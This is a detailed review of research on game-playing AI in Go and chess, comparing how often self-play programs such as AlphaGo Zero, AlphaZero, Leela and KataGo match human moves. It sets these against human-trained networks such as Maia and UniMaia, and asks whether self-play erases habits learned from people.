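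*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay of human games from the last 300 years, in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with the players' moves more often in later games. The increase became steep in 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The slow rise before then suggests that professionals were gradually finding moves that self-play also finds, while much of the steep part is probably copying.

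In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (October 2026) measured "strategic tension", meaning how far the fate of each group of stones and each disputed area depends on the others. To estimate it, they placed a stone at random, had KataGo re-estimate who would end up owning each point, and recorded which groups and areas shifted together. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed roughly level until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, professionals have left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, and in this respect they play more like Leela Zero, an open-source program trained by self-play.

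The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. But in Silver and Hassabis's chart, Crazy Stone is rated about 1,200 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, so professionals had little reason to imitate it. Cerioli and colleagues also found no general shift towards machine habits. Programs in computer tournaments tended to play farther from the previous move and nearer the edge than professionals did, and modern professionals had moved slightly in the opposite direction on both measures.

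The change in openings was also modest by historical standards. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured how much the mix of professional openings shifted from one period to the next. The burst of change after AlphaGo, centred on 2018, was brief and smaller than the upheaval of the mid-twentieth century, but it was concentrated in the part of the game where self-play and tradition had differed most visibly.

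Silver and colleagues give no dates for the GoKifu games behind their figures of 49.0 and 51.3 per cent. Their paper appeared in 2017, the year strong programs became freely available, so players copying those programs could have affected at most a small share of the games.

### Why 39.5 per cent is not a lower score on the same test

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, November 2026) describes image-generating models trained to choose moves in several games, with KataGo's choices as the correct answers in Go. As a point of reference, it reports that the move a human had played matched KataGo's choice in 39.5 per cent of positions. That is about 10 points below AlphaGo Zero's 49 to 51 per cent, but the two measurements differ in nearly every respect, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that programs have moved further from human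 play since 2017.

| Source | Human moves | Program's choice | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Professionals, dates not given | AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 49.0% and 51.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | Professionals, 2011–2015 | ELF OpenGo's network, no search | About 46% |
| Shin and colleagues | Professionals, 1950–2021, first 60 moves | KataGo with search | About 40% |
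| Razlighi and colleagues | Strong amateurs up to 2015, mid-game | KataGo with search | 39.5% |

Razlighi and colleagues used games between strong amateurs on KGS, who probably agree with a superhuman program less often than professionals do. They sampled positions from the middle of each game and discarded those in which the winner was already clear. Leaving out the endgame probably lowers the match rate, because late positions offer fewer reasonable moves. Leaving out the opening probably raises it, but nobody has measured the net effect.

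The largest difference is the search. Razlighi and colleagues let KataGo run 400 simulations and took its most-visited move, while the AlphaGo Zero figures come from a network's first choice without search. KataGo's network alone chose the same move as its search in 74.0 per cent of positions. Since the searched move matched the human move in 39.5 per cent of positions, the network without search could have matched the human move in anywhere from 13.5 to 65.5 per cent. AlphaGo Zero's scores fall well inside that range.

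A fair comparison would score both networks without search on the same professional games, all played before 2016. The 1,000 games that Tian and colleagues used would work. Scoring the opening separately would show whether the programs and the professionals differ mainly there.

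## AlphaGo Master and a 2026 experiment: what a starting habit leaves in the network

AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, so self-play could have overwritten those early habits. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. But DeepMind described it only briefly, as an opponent for AlphaGo Zero, and the published results don't show how human-like its play was.

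### Master's defeat and the effect of human data

Silver and colleagues gave Master and Zero the same type of network, learning algorithm and tree search. In their tournament, with five seconds a move, Master's Elo rating was 4,858 and Zero's was 5,185. A 327-point lead corresponds to winning about 87 per cent of games, which fits Zero's 89–11 win in the match with longer thinking times.

The human games may have held Master back, but the two programs also differed in other ways. Master kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted input features, facts about the position that the programmers chose to compute for the network, such as how many liberties a string has. It also kept the rollouts, which take up computing time and depend on a fast policy that plays much worse than the main network. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Silver and colleagues don't report how large Master's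 network was or how much self-play it had.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" concludes that pure self-play ends up much stronger than training on human data. Its evidence is that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than both a network that only imitated people and the earlier versions of AlphaGo. But the imitation network had no self-play, and the earlier versions differed from Zero in more than their use of human games. A run of Zero that started from human-trained weights, with everything else unchanged, would have isolated the effect of the human data, but the paper doesn't include one.

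The 2016 program's rollout policy had learned from human games. If Master used the same policy, some human influence remained in its evaluations, however much self-play changed the main network.

Silver and colleagues list move-matching accuracy for the human-trained network and for Zero's two networks, but not for Master, and DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a figure since. That figure might not have shown whether Master kept its human habits. The human-trained network matched professional moves only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the Zero networks did, and Master would probably have scored somewhere between them either way. The choice of test games can matter more than that gap, since the human-trained network scored about 6 points lower on professional games than on amateur ones. A better test would use only positions where the human-trained network and Zero choose different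 moves, and count how often Master's network agrees with each.

### How quickly a costly habit should fade

A rough calculation can indicate which habits could have survived the training loop. Suppose the human-trained network gives a popular move A a probability of 92 per cent and a slightly better move B 8 per cent. If the difference in value between them, d, is small, each round of search and distillation lowers the log-odds of A (the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) by about d√N/c. With N = 1,600 simulations, c = 1.5 and d = 0.01, the log-odds fall by about 0.27 per round.

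AlphaGo Zero's first run produced about 196 batches of games. If each batch counts as one round, A would lose its lead within about ten rounds. But the network trained on the latest 500,000 games, or 20 batches, so its targets mixed new visit shares with old ones, which slows the drift roughly tenfold. On these assumptions, A's share would fall from 92 to about 8 per cent over the whole run if A were worse by 0.01, but only to about 88 per cent if it were worse by 0.001.

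Real value estimates are noisy, and Master's settings are unknown, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that self-play removes habits that noticeably weaken play but can leave almost harmless ones for a long time.

A harmful habit could also survive if self-play stopped producing the positions in which it matters. Training uses only positions from recent games, so if Master stopped playing an opening, its replies to that opening would change only as a side effect of training on other positions.

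### Human-trained starts in other board games

Crazyhouse is a chess variant in which a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) started self-play from a network trained on human expert games. After about a million self-play games, the program had gained roughly 370 Elo points.

Czech also tracked how often 42 opening positions occurred in self-play. The two most popular human openings, the Giuoco Piano and the Hungarian Defence, quickly became rare, which Czech attributes mainly to White's overwhelming win rate. In both, Black answers the same three White moves by developing a bishop. In some other openings, including the Two Knights Defence, where Black answers those moves with a knight, the program found enough good lines to limit White's advantage.

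This is fairly direct evidence that self-play removes a human habit that loses games. It is less clear how much of the change was in the network, because the games also depended on search and on randomly chosen opening moves. Czech attributes the frequency of two unusual openings, the Grob and the Polish, to the random choices.

The thesis doesn't show whether the network became less human-like overall. A network of the same design had matched 60.3 per cent of moves in human games, but during self-play Czech measured accuracy only on the program's own games, which shows how well the network predicts its own search.

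Hu, Liu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trained a network on 141,484 recorded games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and then ran three rounds of self-play. They also don't report how often the network matched human moves afterwards, and all their test games ended in draws. No board-game experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have started with a network trained on human games and tracked how often it matched human moves during self-play.

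### Stored in the weights or supplied by the search

A habit is stored in the network's weights if it remains when the part of the search that favours it is switched off. If it disappears, the search was supplying it. Only a stored habit can be overwritten. Search can also hide a stored habit by finding a better move, in which case the habit reappears when the search is shorter.

Search can hide human-like play that remains in a network's weights. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2, a network trained on human games, to 16 leading chess players of the twentieth century. It matched 45.5 per cent of a player's moves on average, but 26.3 per cent when they added a search of 100 simulations and left the weights unchanged. Someone who tested only the program with search could have concluded that training had erased much of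 its human-like play.

The size of the drop probably depends on the search settings, since Jacob and colleagues found changes of only about a point with 50 simulations. It also depends on the measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compared the kinds of board change that the program and the player tended to produce, using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. By this measure, search brought the program closer to the player, though they caution that search may only have smoothed the distribution.

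Search can also make a program's choices more human-like. The system in *Matilda* takes the 16 most likely moves from Maia-3, whose weights stay fixed, and evaluates them with the chess engine Stockfish. A small network trained on human games then re-ranks the moves. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy in predicting their moves from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The gain was largest where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical refutation and the player avoided that move, presumably by looking ahead.

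### A tactical prior switched on and off

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of a behaviour ends up in the weights. In the 2026 version of the paper, they trained small AlphaZero-style programs from random weights in 19×19 Go and in 9×9 Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. Some programs trained with a tactical prior, a set of hand-written rules that directs the search towards urgent moves. In Gomoku these include completing or blocking a five, and in Go they include capturing or rescuing stones with one liberty left.

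The rules affected only the search prior for the current position. The soft version increased the prior of urgent moves by a factor of up to about 11 in Gomoku and 55 in Go, before rescaling. The forced version limited the search to urgent moves whenever there were any. The network never received the rules' output as an input, so it could learn from them only through the search's visit shares and the resulting games.

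For each game, Li and colleagues trained one program without the prior, one with the soft version and one with the forced version, all from the same initial weights. They repeated this with three random seeds. After 40 rounds of training, they tested the programs on positions that required a defensive reply, with 32 simulations per move. Separate code worked out every correct reply from the rules of the game.

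| Game | Prior during training | Correct replies, prior off in testing | Correct replies, forced prior on in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | None | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku | Soft | 26.5% | Not in the final test |
| Gomoku | Forced | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | None | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go | Soft | 31.6% | Not in the final test |
| Go | Forced | 33.8% | 99.6% |

With the prior off, the programs that had trained with it still did much better than those that hadn't. This difference must come from the weights, because the programs were otherwise identical in testing. The soft version worked about as well as the forced one, so the network could learn the behaviour without having the alternatives removed.

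The scores near 100 per cent are weak evidence of learning, because the forced prior restricts the search to moves that are almost always correct. Even programs trained without the prior reached 100 and 99.4 per cent when it was on. A conventional comparison between a program with the prior throughout and one that never had it would show a gain of about 86 points in Gomoku, but only 12.6 points of that gain remained when the prior was off. In Go, the corresponding figures are 99 and 33.2 points.

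The stored part also differed between the two games. In Go, forced training raised the probability that the network gave to correct tactical moves from 0.3 to 24.0 per cent. In Gomoku, it rose only from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, although correct replies nearly doubled. Li and colleagues think that training in Gomoku reordered a few plausible moves near the top of the network's ranking, and that the ordinary search, which still ran with the tactical prior off, amplified the difference. A disposition can therefore change which move the program plays even when it is too weak to show clearly in the network's probabilities.

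### Familiar and unfamiliar shapes

The learned defences hardly carried over to unfamiliar shapes. In one Gomoku run, the program trained with the forced prior found a correct reply in 47 of 271 new positions with familiar shapes (17.3 per cent), while the program trained without it found none. On 1,500 positions with shapes absent from training, the first program found 67 correct replies and the second found 48, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The network seems to have learned particular patterns more than a general rule about answering threats. If human habits behave the same way, they could appear intact in tests on common openings but be almost absent in tests on unusual positions.

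Self-play may also have erased a behaviour in the run without the prior. After two rounds of training, that program answered 5.5 per cent of the familiar positions correctly, and after 40 rounds it answered none correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary self-play drifted away from defences the network had found by chance. But 5.5 per cent is only 15 positions in a single run, so the drop could easily be noise.

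The decline was clearer when the soft prior stayed on in testing. On the unfamiliar shapes, the network initially replied correctly in about 97 per cent of positions, but by the end of training it did so in 55 to 61 per cent. The bonus for urgent moves was fixed, and the network's own probabilities had become sharp enough to outweigh it. A fixed bonus for human moves might lose influence in the same way as a network becomes more confident in other moves.

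### Limits of the experiment

All these programs were weak. Each Go run used a four-block network and about 1,300 self-play games, compared with 20 blocks and 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. A stronger program might learn to answer most threats on its own, which would shrink the prior's effect. Li and colleagues also say that three seeds are too few to credibly estimate the variation between runs.

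More importantly, the prior stayed on through all 40 rounds of training, so the experiment shows what was in the weights when the prior was removed, but not whether further self-play would have overwritten it. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) comes closer to testing this. It describes programs for three board games that used extra search techniques only in the early rounds of self-play. They reached higher Elo ratings than programs without these techniques, but the ratings don't show whether any particular habit from the early rounds remained.

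To measure how long the stored behaviour lasts, researchers could continue Li and colleagues' runs without the prior and repeat the defensive tests every few rounds. But blocking a winning threat is good play, so self-play could preserve it for that reason. A fairer test of what happened to Master's human habits would start from a network trained on human games and track a customary move that is no better than its alternatives.

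## Chess: AlphaZero trained on self-play, Maia on human games

AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned chess from self-play alone, while Maia, a closely related family of networks, learned from human games alone. Comparing them shows how much of human chess a network discovers through self-play and how much it misses. The comparison can't test whether self-play overwrites human-like play, because none of these networks trained on both.

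### AlphaZero and twelve popular openings

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that applies the AlphaGo Zero method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The chess network started from random weights and had no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Because many chess games end in draws, it learned to predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained program won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

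The team checked whether AlphaZero had discovered the openings that people play, using the twelve that each occurred more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero had found all twelve and played each one frequently in self-play. Silver and colleagues plot each opening's share of the self-play games during training but don't give the numbers.

Random play would reach some of these openings much more often than others. The Reti Opening, as the team defines it, is a single knight move by each side. White and Black each have 20 legal first moves, so two players moving at random would reach it once in 400 games. The longest opening on the list is a form of the Ruy Lopez, in which both sides advance the king's pawn and bring out a knight, White's bishop attacks Black's knight, and Black moves a pawn to a6. Random players would reach this position less than once in a million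 games, so its frequent appearance is much better evidence of convergence. AlphaZero's preferred play from there also leads to a standard position of the Closed Ruy Lopez, which masters have played for more than a century.

AlphaZero also played Stockfish 100 times from each of the twelve openings. It won 290 of the 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, so it could handle the positions people favour, though it might have avoided some of them if choosing its own opening moves.

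### Reading human concepts from the network

A network can play the same openings as people without representing positions in terms people would recognize. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021) investigated this by training AlphaZero again, for a million steps, and examining its activations, the numbers that each of its 20 layers passes to the next. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which programmers built from human chess knowledge to score features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. The team wrote 116 more, for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

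For each concept, layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts the concept's value from the layer's activations. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 if the probe predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The board already contains the information needed to work out each concept, so a probe measures how accessible the network has made that information. A penalty kept each probe from using many activations, so that a high score would mean the network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation.

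Many concepts were hard to detect in AlphaZero's network at first and became much easier to detect from about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training. The probes for Stockfish's overall score of a position improved after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. By 64,000 steps, their r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without search. A second training run produced very similar results.

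Some concepts never became readable to a linear probe, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. Others, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easier to read in the early layers than in the later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network may compute them as intermediate steps and then discard them or store them in a form that the probe can't read.

The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's own estimate of who was winning. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight from 32,000. Human beginners also learn material first. When the researchers used only piece counts, the fitted piece values approached the conventional ones of about five pawns for a rook and nine for a queen.

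Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, drew similar conclusions from games between saved versions of the network. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, while the version at 32,000 steps evaluated material well but underestimated the attacks of the version at 64,000.

This is good evidence that self-play arrives at many human concepts, but it is weaker evidence about human-like play. A probe may detect something that only tends to accompany a concept, and it doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Two players can also notice the same features of a position and weigh them differently. Most of these concepts are built into Stockfish, yet in the tests described below it matched human moves less often than the strongest version of Leela did.

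The probes could also find only concepts that people had already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for new ones and found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. It extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to four leading grandmasters through example positions, and all four then did better than their baseline. Four players is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what self-play finds beyond human practice.

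### Opening preferences and human history

McGrath and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's openings developed with five centuries of recorded games. In the 135 games they had from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began with 1.e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares. Other first moves became more common later. AlphaZero went in the opposite direction, starting with equal probabilities for all 20 first moves and then narrowing its choices.

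The table shows this as entropy, which is higher when choices are more evenly spread. The last column gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

| First move by White | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
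| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero ended with a wider spread of first moves than top players, partly because its self-play, like AlphaGo Zero's, included deliberate randomness that kept some probability on even poor moves. The human figures are also limited, because few games survive from before 1800 and those may not be typical.

Most of the narrowing happened between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, soon after the network had learned the value of the pieces. The probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 (the same advance by the queen's pawn) rose quickly during this period. The combined probability of Black's four best-known pawn replies to 1.e4 rose from 20 per cent, their share under random play, to 80 per cent. In games that began with 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured 2.d4 before settling on 2.Nf3, the knight move people usually choose. The network picked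 out familiar moves within a few per cent of its training, whereas people took centuries to broaden their repertoire.

The two histories also differ on the Ruy Lopez. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6. Players long considered the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random seeds and recorded the probability each finished network gave to these replies.

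| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 (traditional) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

Two runs settled on the traditional move and two on the Berlin, although the method was the same each time. McGrath and colleagues point out that chess theorists see no major difference between the two moves, so the split is less surprising than how one-sided every run became. In the earlier worked example, the training loop largely preserves a preference between equally good moves, but it doesn't turn even odds into nine to one. Small differences in the value estimates may have tipped each run toward one move and then reinforced themselves, because a network that plays one reply more often also gets more practice in the positions that follow.

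The split makes it harder to test whether self-play overwrites imitated play. Suppose a program first trained to imitate people still answered the Ruy Lopez with 3...a6 after long self-play. Half of the runs without human data also ended up playing that move, so comparing the program with a single run from random weights would be misleading about half the time. A fair test needs several such runs to estimate how often self-play reaches the human choice by itself.

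### Maia: an AlphaZero-style network trained on human games

For Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept the general design of AlphaZero's network, as implemented in Leela, but replaced the self-play games with human games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The policy output learned to predict the move a person made, and the value output learned to predict who won. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in its band. The average rating on Lichess was 1525 at the time.

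Maia's networks were small, with 6 blocks of 64 channels, compared with 20 blocks of 256 channels in McGrath and colleagues' AlphaZero. A version with 24 blocks and 320 channels predicted human moves only slightly better. Maia plays the move its policy network rates most likely and does not use search, because search made its predictions worse.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia with two kinds of weakened engine, Stockfish limited to searching 1 to 15 half-moves ahead and versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. The table gives each program's best match rate and the rating band where it occurred. Leela's version numbers come from its own internal rating scale, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings.

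| Program | Best-matched players | Match rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100–1199 | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500–1599 | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900–1999 | 1900s | 52.9% |
| Leela 1000 (early in training) | 1100s | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400s | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 (strongest) | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900s | 35.4% |
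| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900s | 41.1% |

Each Maia network predicted human moves best near the rating it had trained on, usually one band above it, and was less accurate for players rated above or below that. Leela 2700, by contrast, matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Every version of Stockfish did better on stronger players, and the version that searched deepest was the best of them even at predicting fairly weak players. Cutting a strong program's search or training therefore doesn't make it err as weak players do, even if it wins as often as they do.

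Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one obvious move as in positions with several good ones. Maia was also almost always better at predicting blunders. Both results count against the idea that Maia had only learned to play more sensible chess than a half-trained Leela.

The strongest Leela network chose the same move as the Maia trained on 1900-rated players in 63 per cent of the test positions. It agreed less often with Stockfish at depth 15 (47 per cent) and with the much weaker Leela 2200 (48 per cent), and it matched at most 46 per cent of actual human moves. Maia's first choice is the move it predicts to be most popular, which leaves out much of the variation between individual players. The self-play network therefore comes closer to the typical human move than to the move a particular person made.

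These figures can also be used for a rough version of the test suggested earlier for AlphaGo Master, which looks only at positions where the two networks choose different moves. At 1900, Maia's match rate was 6.9 percentage points higher than Leela's, and all of that lead must come from these positions. If the 63 per cent agreement also holds for 1900-rated players, they make up 37 per cent of the total, and Maia's match rate in them was about 19 points higher than Leela's. The overall gap can therefore be much smaller than the difference in the positions where learning from people matters.

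### Whether Maia started from Leela's weights

Later papers disagree about how Maia was trained. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes it as Leela networks fine-tuned on human games, which would mean that it started from weights learned in self-play and then learned to imitate people. Sogliuzzo and colleagues say that it has AlphaZero's architecture but was trained only on human games. If Maia was fine-tuned, some of its skill would come from self-play, and its play could show whether imitation overwrites habits learned by training to win.

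The 2020 paper supports the second account. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that they reused Leela's architecture but trained it on human games instead of self-play games. They describe the training schedule in detail and don't mention starting weights. They also chose the network's size themselves, weighing accuracy against the computation required, and they note that 12 million games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. The paper doesn't use the phrase "from scratch", but nothing in it suggests that Maia started with weights from self-play. The confusion may come from a later project that fine-tuned Maia itself on the games of individual players.

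### From Maia to Maia-3

Since 2020, networks trained on human games have become better at predicting human moves. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. Allie (2025) treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence. Maia-3 (2026) is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and takes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. Monroe and colleagues compared them on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, leaving out opening moves and positions where a player was short of time.

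| Model | Match rate | Parameters (adjustable weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |

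Part of the progress comes from giving the network more information. Maia-3 takes the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and Monroe and colleagues found that this history substantially improved its predictions. In their comparison, Maia and Maia-2 were given only the current position. GPT-3.5, which was also given the earlier moves, outscored both, although it isn't a chess model.

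Making the network larger now improves accuracy less than it used to. The largest Maia-3 has about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest and is 1.7 percentage points more accurate. Dziwniel and Lu reproduced Maia-3's 57.1 per cent accuracy, and it scored 57.5 per cent on games played in May 2026 that were filtered in the same way. Their own clock-aware network of the same size scored 57.9 per cent. When they added bullet games (very fast games) and positions in which players were short of time, Maia-3 scored 55.5 per cent and their network scored 56.8 per cent. These small gains suggest that predictors of the average player at a given rating may be approaching their limit.

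According to *Matilda*, Maia-3 matches 62.4 per cent of moves by players rated 2500 to 2600 in blitz and rapid games, but only 59.8 per cent by those rated 2900 to 3000. Unfiltered games above 2800 are also unreliable for measuring human-like play. Before the *Matilda* project removed them, accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules made up 59 to 77 per cent of the 2900–3000 samples and 76 to 98 per cent of those above 3000. A self-play network tested on these unfiltered games would look human-like partly because it was matching other engines.

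Monroe and colleagues also trained the Maia-3 architecture for playing strength, using a fixed set of games that Leela had played against itself. The training target was the search's distribution over moves instead of a human move. In matches between complete engines with search, the new network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older network of similar size did. The same architecture can therefore produce either a good predictor of human moves or a stronger engine, depending mostly on the training games.

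### How often current self-play networks match people

Siu and Istead tested a recent Leela network called BT4 on several sets of human games, using its top-ranked move without search. BT4 has about 210 million parameters and the same square-based architecture as Maia-3.

| Human games | Leela BT4 | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz games from Allie's test | 41.3% | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Maia's 2020 benchmark, 11.3 million positions | 43.1% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
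| Rapid games from Maia-2's test | 40.8% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Over-the-board games, 2020–2024 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.6% |

The scores for Maia and Maia-2 on Allie's blitz games differ by up to 1.2 points from those Monroe and colleagues report, probably because the two teams prepared the positions differently. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between papers.

On online games, the self-play network matches human moves 8 to 10 percentage points less often than Maia. It also does no better than the strongest Leela of 2020, which matched 46.0 per cent of moves by 1900-rated players, though that was the rating band it matched best, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg don't say how much search it used. Siu and Istead also report that a smaller Leela network, BT3, matched human moves better than BT4. As with ELF OpenGo, further gains in strength haven't brought more agreement with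 people.

Maia's lead over Leela in predicting human moves nearly disappears in over-the-board games. Maia learned from online players rated below 2000, and many tournament players are stronger than that. Leela also matches human moves more often in these games than in online ones, which fits the idea that self-play converges mostly on good moves and that stronger players make more of them. But this test set, unlike the online ones, includes opening moves, which tournament players often prepare with engines, so some of the agreement may come from people copying programs.

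In Go, the gap was only 5.3 points for AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network, possibly because of a similar mismatch between amateur training games and professional test games.

### UniMaia: a frozen self-play network that learns to predict people

UniMaia reverses the usual order by training on human data after self-play. Siu and Istead froze the weights of Leela's BT4 network and attached a trainable copy of its layers. After each layer, the copy adds a correction to the frozen network's activations. The copy also receives a text prompt, such as a description of the players' ratings and the opening, processed by a language model built for chess. The corrections start at zero, so before the copy is trained, the system chooses the same moves as Leela.

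Training on human games raised the match rate on Allie's test from 41.3 to 55.5 per cent. This training used about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. In smaller experiments during development, the best versions used only 196,608 positions from games played in 2013 and reached about 53 per cent on a sample of 11,225 positions from Maia's benchmark. On the same sample, BT4 alone matched 42.6 per cent and the original Maia, trained on millions of games, matched 50.7 per cent.

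A 10-point gain from so little human data suggests that the self-play network already computed most of what is needed to predict a person's move. Maia has to learn from human games how pieces interact, which moves make threats and which lose material, whereas BT4 had learned all of that through self-play. Using probes, McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in a network trained without any human games, which suggests the same thing.

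This result doesn't show that a model of human play can be read out of the frozen network. The trainable copy has about as many parameters as BT4 and starts from BT4's weights, so it had plenty of room to learn new behaviour. Smaller additions to a frozen Leela network did much worse. One design, which let the prompt influence the position only once, before the network's main layers, and retrained the final policy output, matched 43.2 per cent of moves in the same sample. Another, which inserted the prompt at every layer, matched 33.8 per cent. When Siu and Istead allowed all the weights to change, the two designs reached 50.9 and 51.2 per cent. If human preferences had been easy to read from the frozen activations, the small additions should have been enough.

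The language model may also have contributed some knowledge of human play, since on its own it matched 43.4 per cent of the moves in Allie's test. A cleaner experiment would attach the same trainable branch to a frozen network with random weights and to one trained on human games, and compare how much human data each needed. Without those controls, UniMaia shows that features learned in self-play help predict human moves, but not how they compare with features learned from human games.

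Having these features also doesn't give a network a human player's tendencies. It can represent that a pawn is hanging (undefended and under attack) without tending to overlook it, as a beginner might. UniMaia had to learn from human games how often players at each rating overlook such things.

UniMaia partly reverted to stronger play when the prompt specified a rating far below 600, the lowest in its training data. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen Leela network, which influences play more where there are no human examples. This suggests that the network's original tendencies remain after training on human games. Because the design keeps Leela's weights fixed, the result doesn't test whether such training can overwrite those tendencies. But it is a reminder that a program can seem fully retrained on familiar inputs and still revert to earlier behavior on unfamiliar ones.

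### KataGo's human-imitation network

In 2024, the KataGo project, which already had self-play networks for Go, added one trained to imitate people, as Maia does in chess. *Matilda* describes this human network as predicting moves according to a player's strength and era. KataGo can also use its predictions in the main program's search to play strongly in a human style.

The era setting is useful because human Go changed so much after 2016. With it, researchers could compare a self-play network separately with players from 2010 and from 2020. They could also use KL divergence, since the human network gives a probability for every legal move, whereas a game record contains only the move played.

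The *Matilda* project repeated its chess experiment in Go, using this network and KataGo's analysis. As in chess, information from search improved predictions of expert moves.

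## KataGo: mistakes a human amateur would not make

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its main networks learned from self-play, so, like AlphaGo Zero's, they can't test whether self-play overwrites skills learned by imitating people, but they do show which human skills self-play fails to teach. For example, a program that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo by surrounding a ring-shaped group of its stones, a threat that novices can learn to counter.

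### What KataGo learned from

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo's first main training run, which started from random play and used no human games. The run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. The final network was stronger than ELF OpenGo and took about a fiftieth of the computation to train.

Some of the reduction in computation came from knowledge of Go that Wu built into the program, though none of it was about which moves people play. The network learned to predict the final score and who would end up owning each point, as well as who would win. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, the ownership target identified that corner. The network also received some precomputed facts about the position, such as which stones a ladder could capture.

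KataGo also saved computing time by varying the size of its searches. On a quarter of the turns, it ran a full search of 600 simulations, later 1,000, and recorded the result for training. On the other turns, it ran only 100 to 200 simulations, which let it finish more games in the same computing time.

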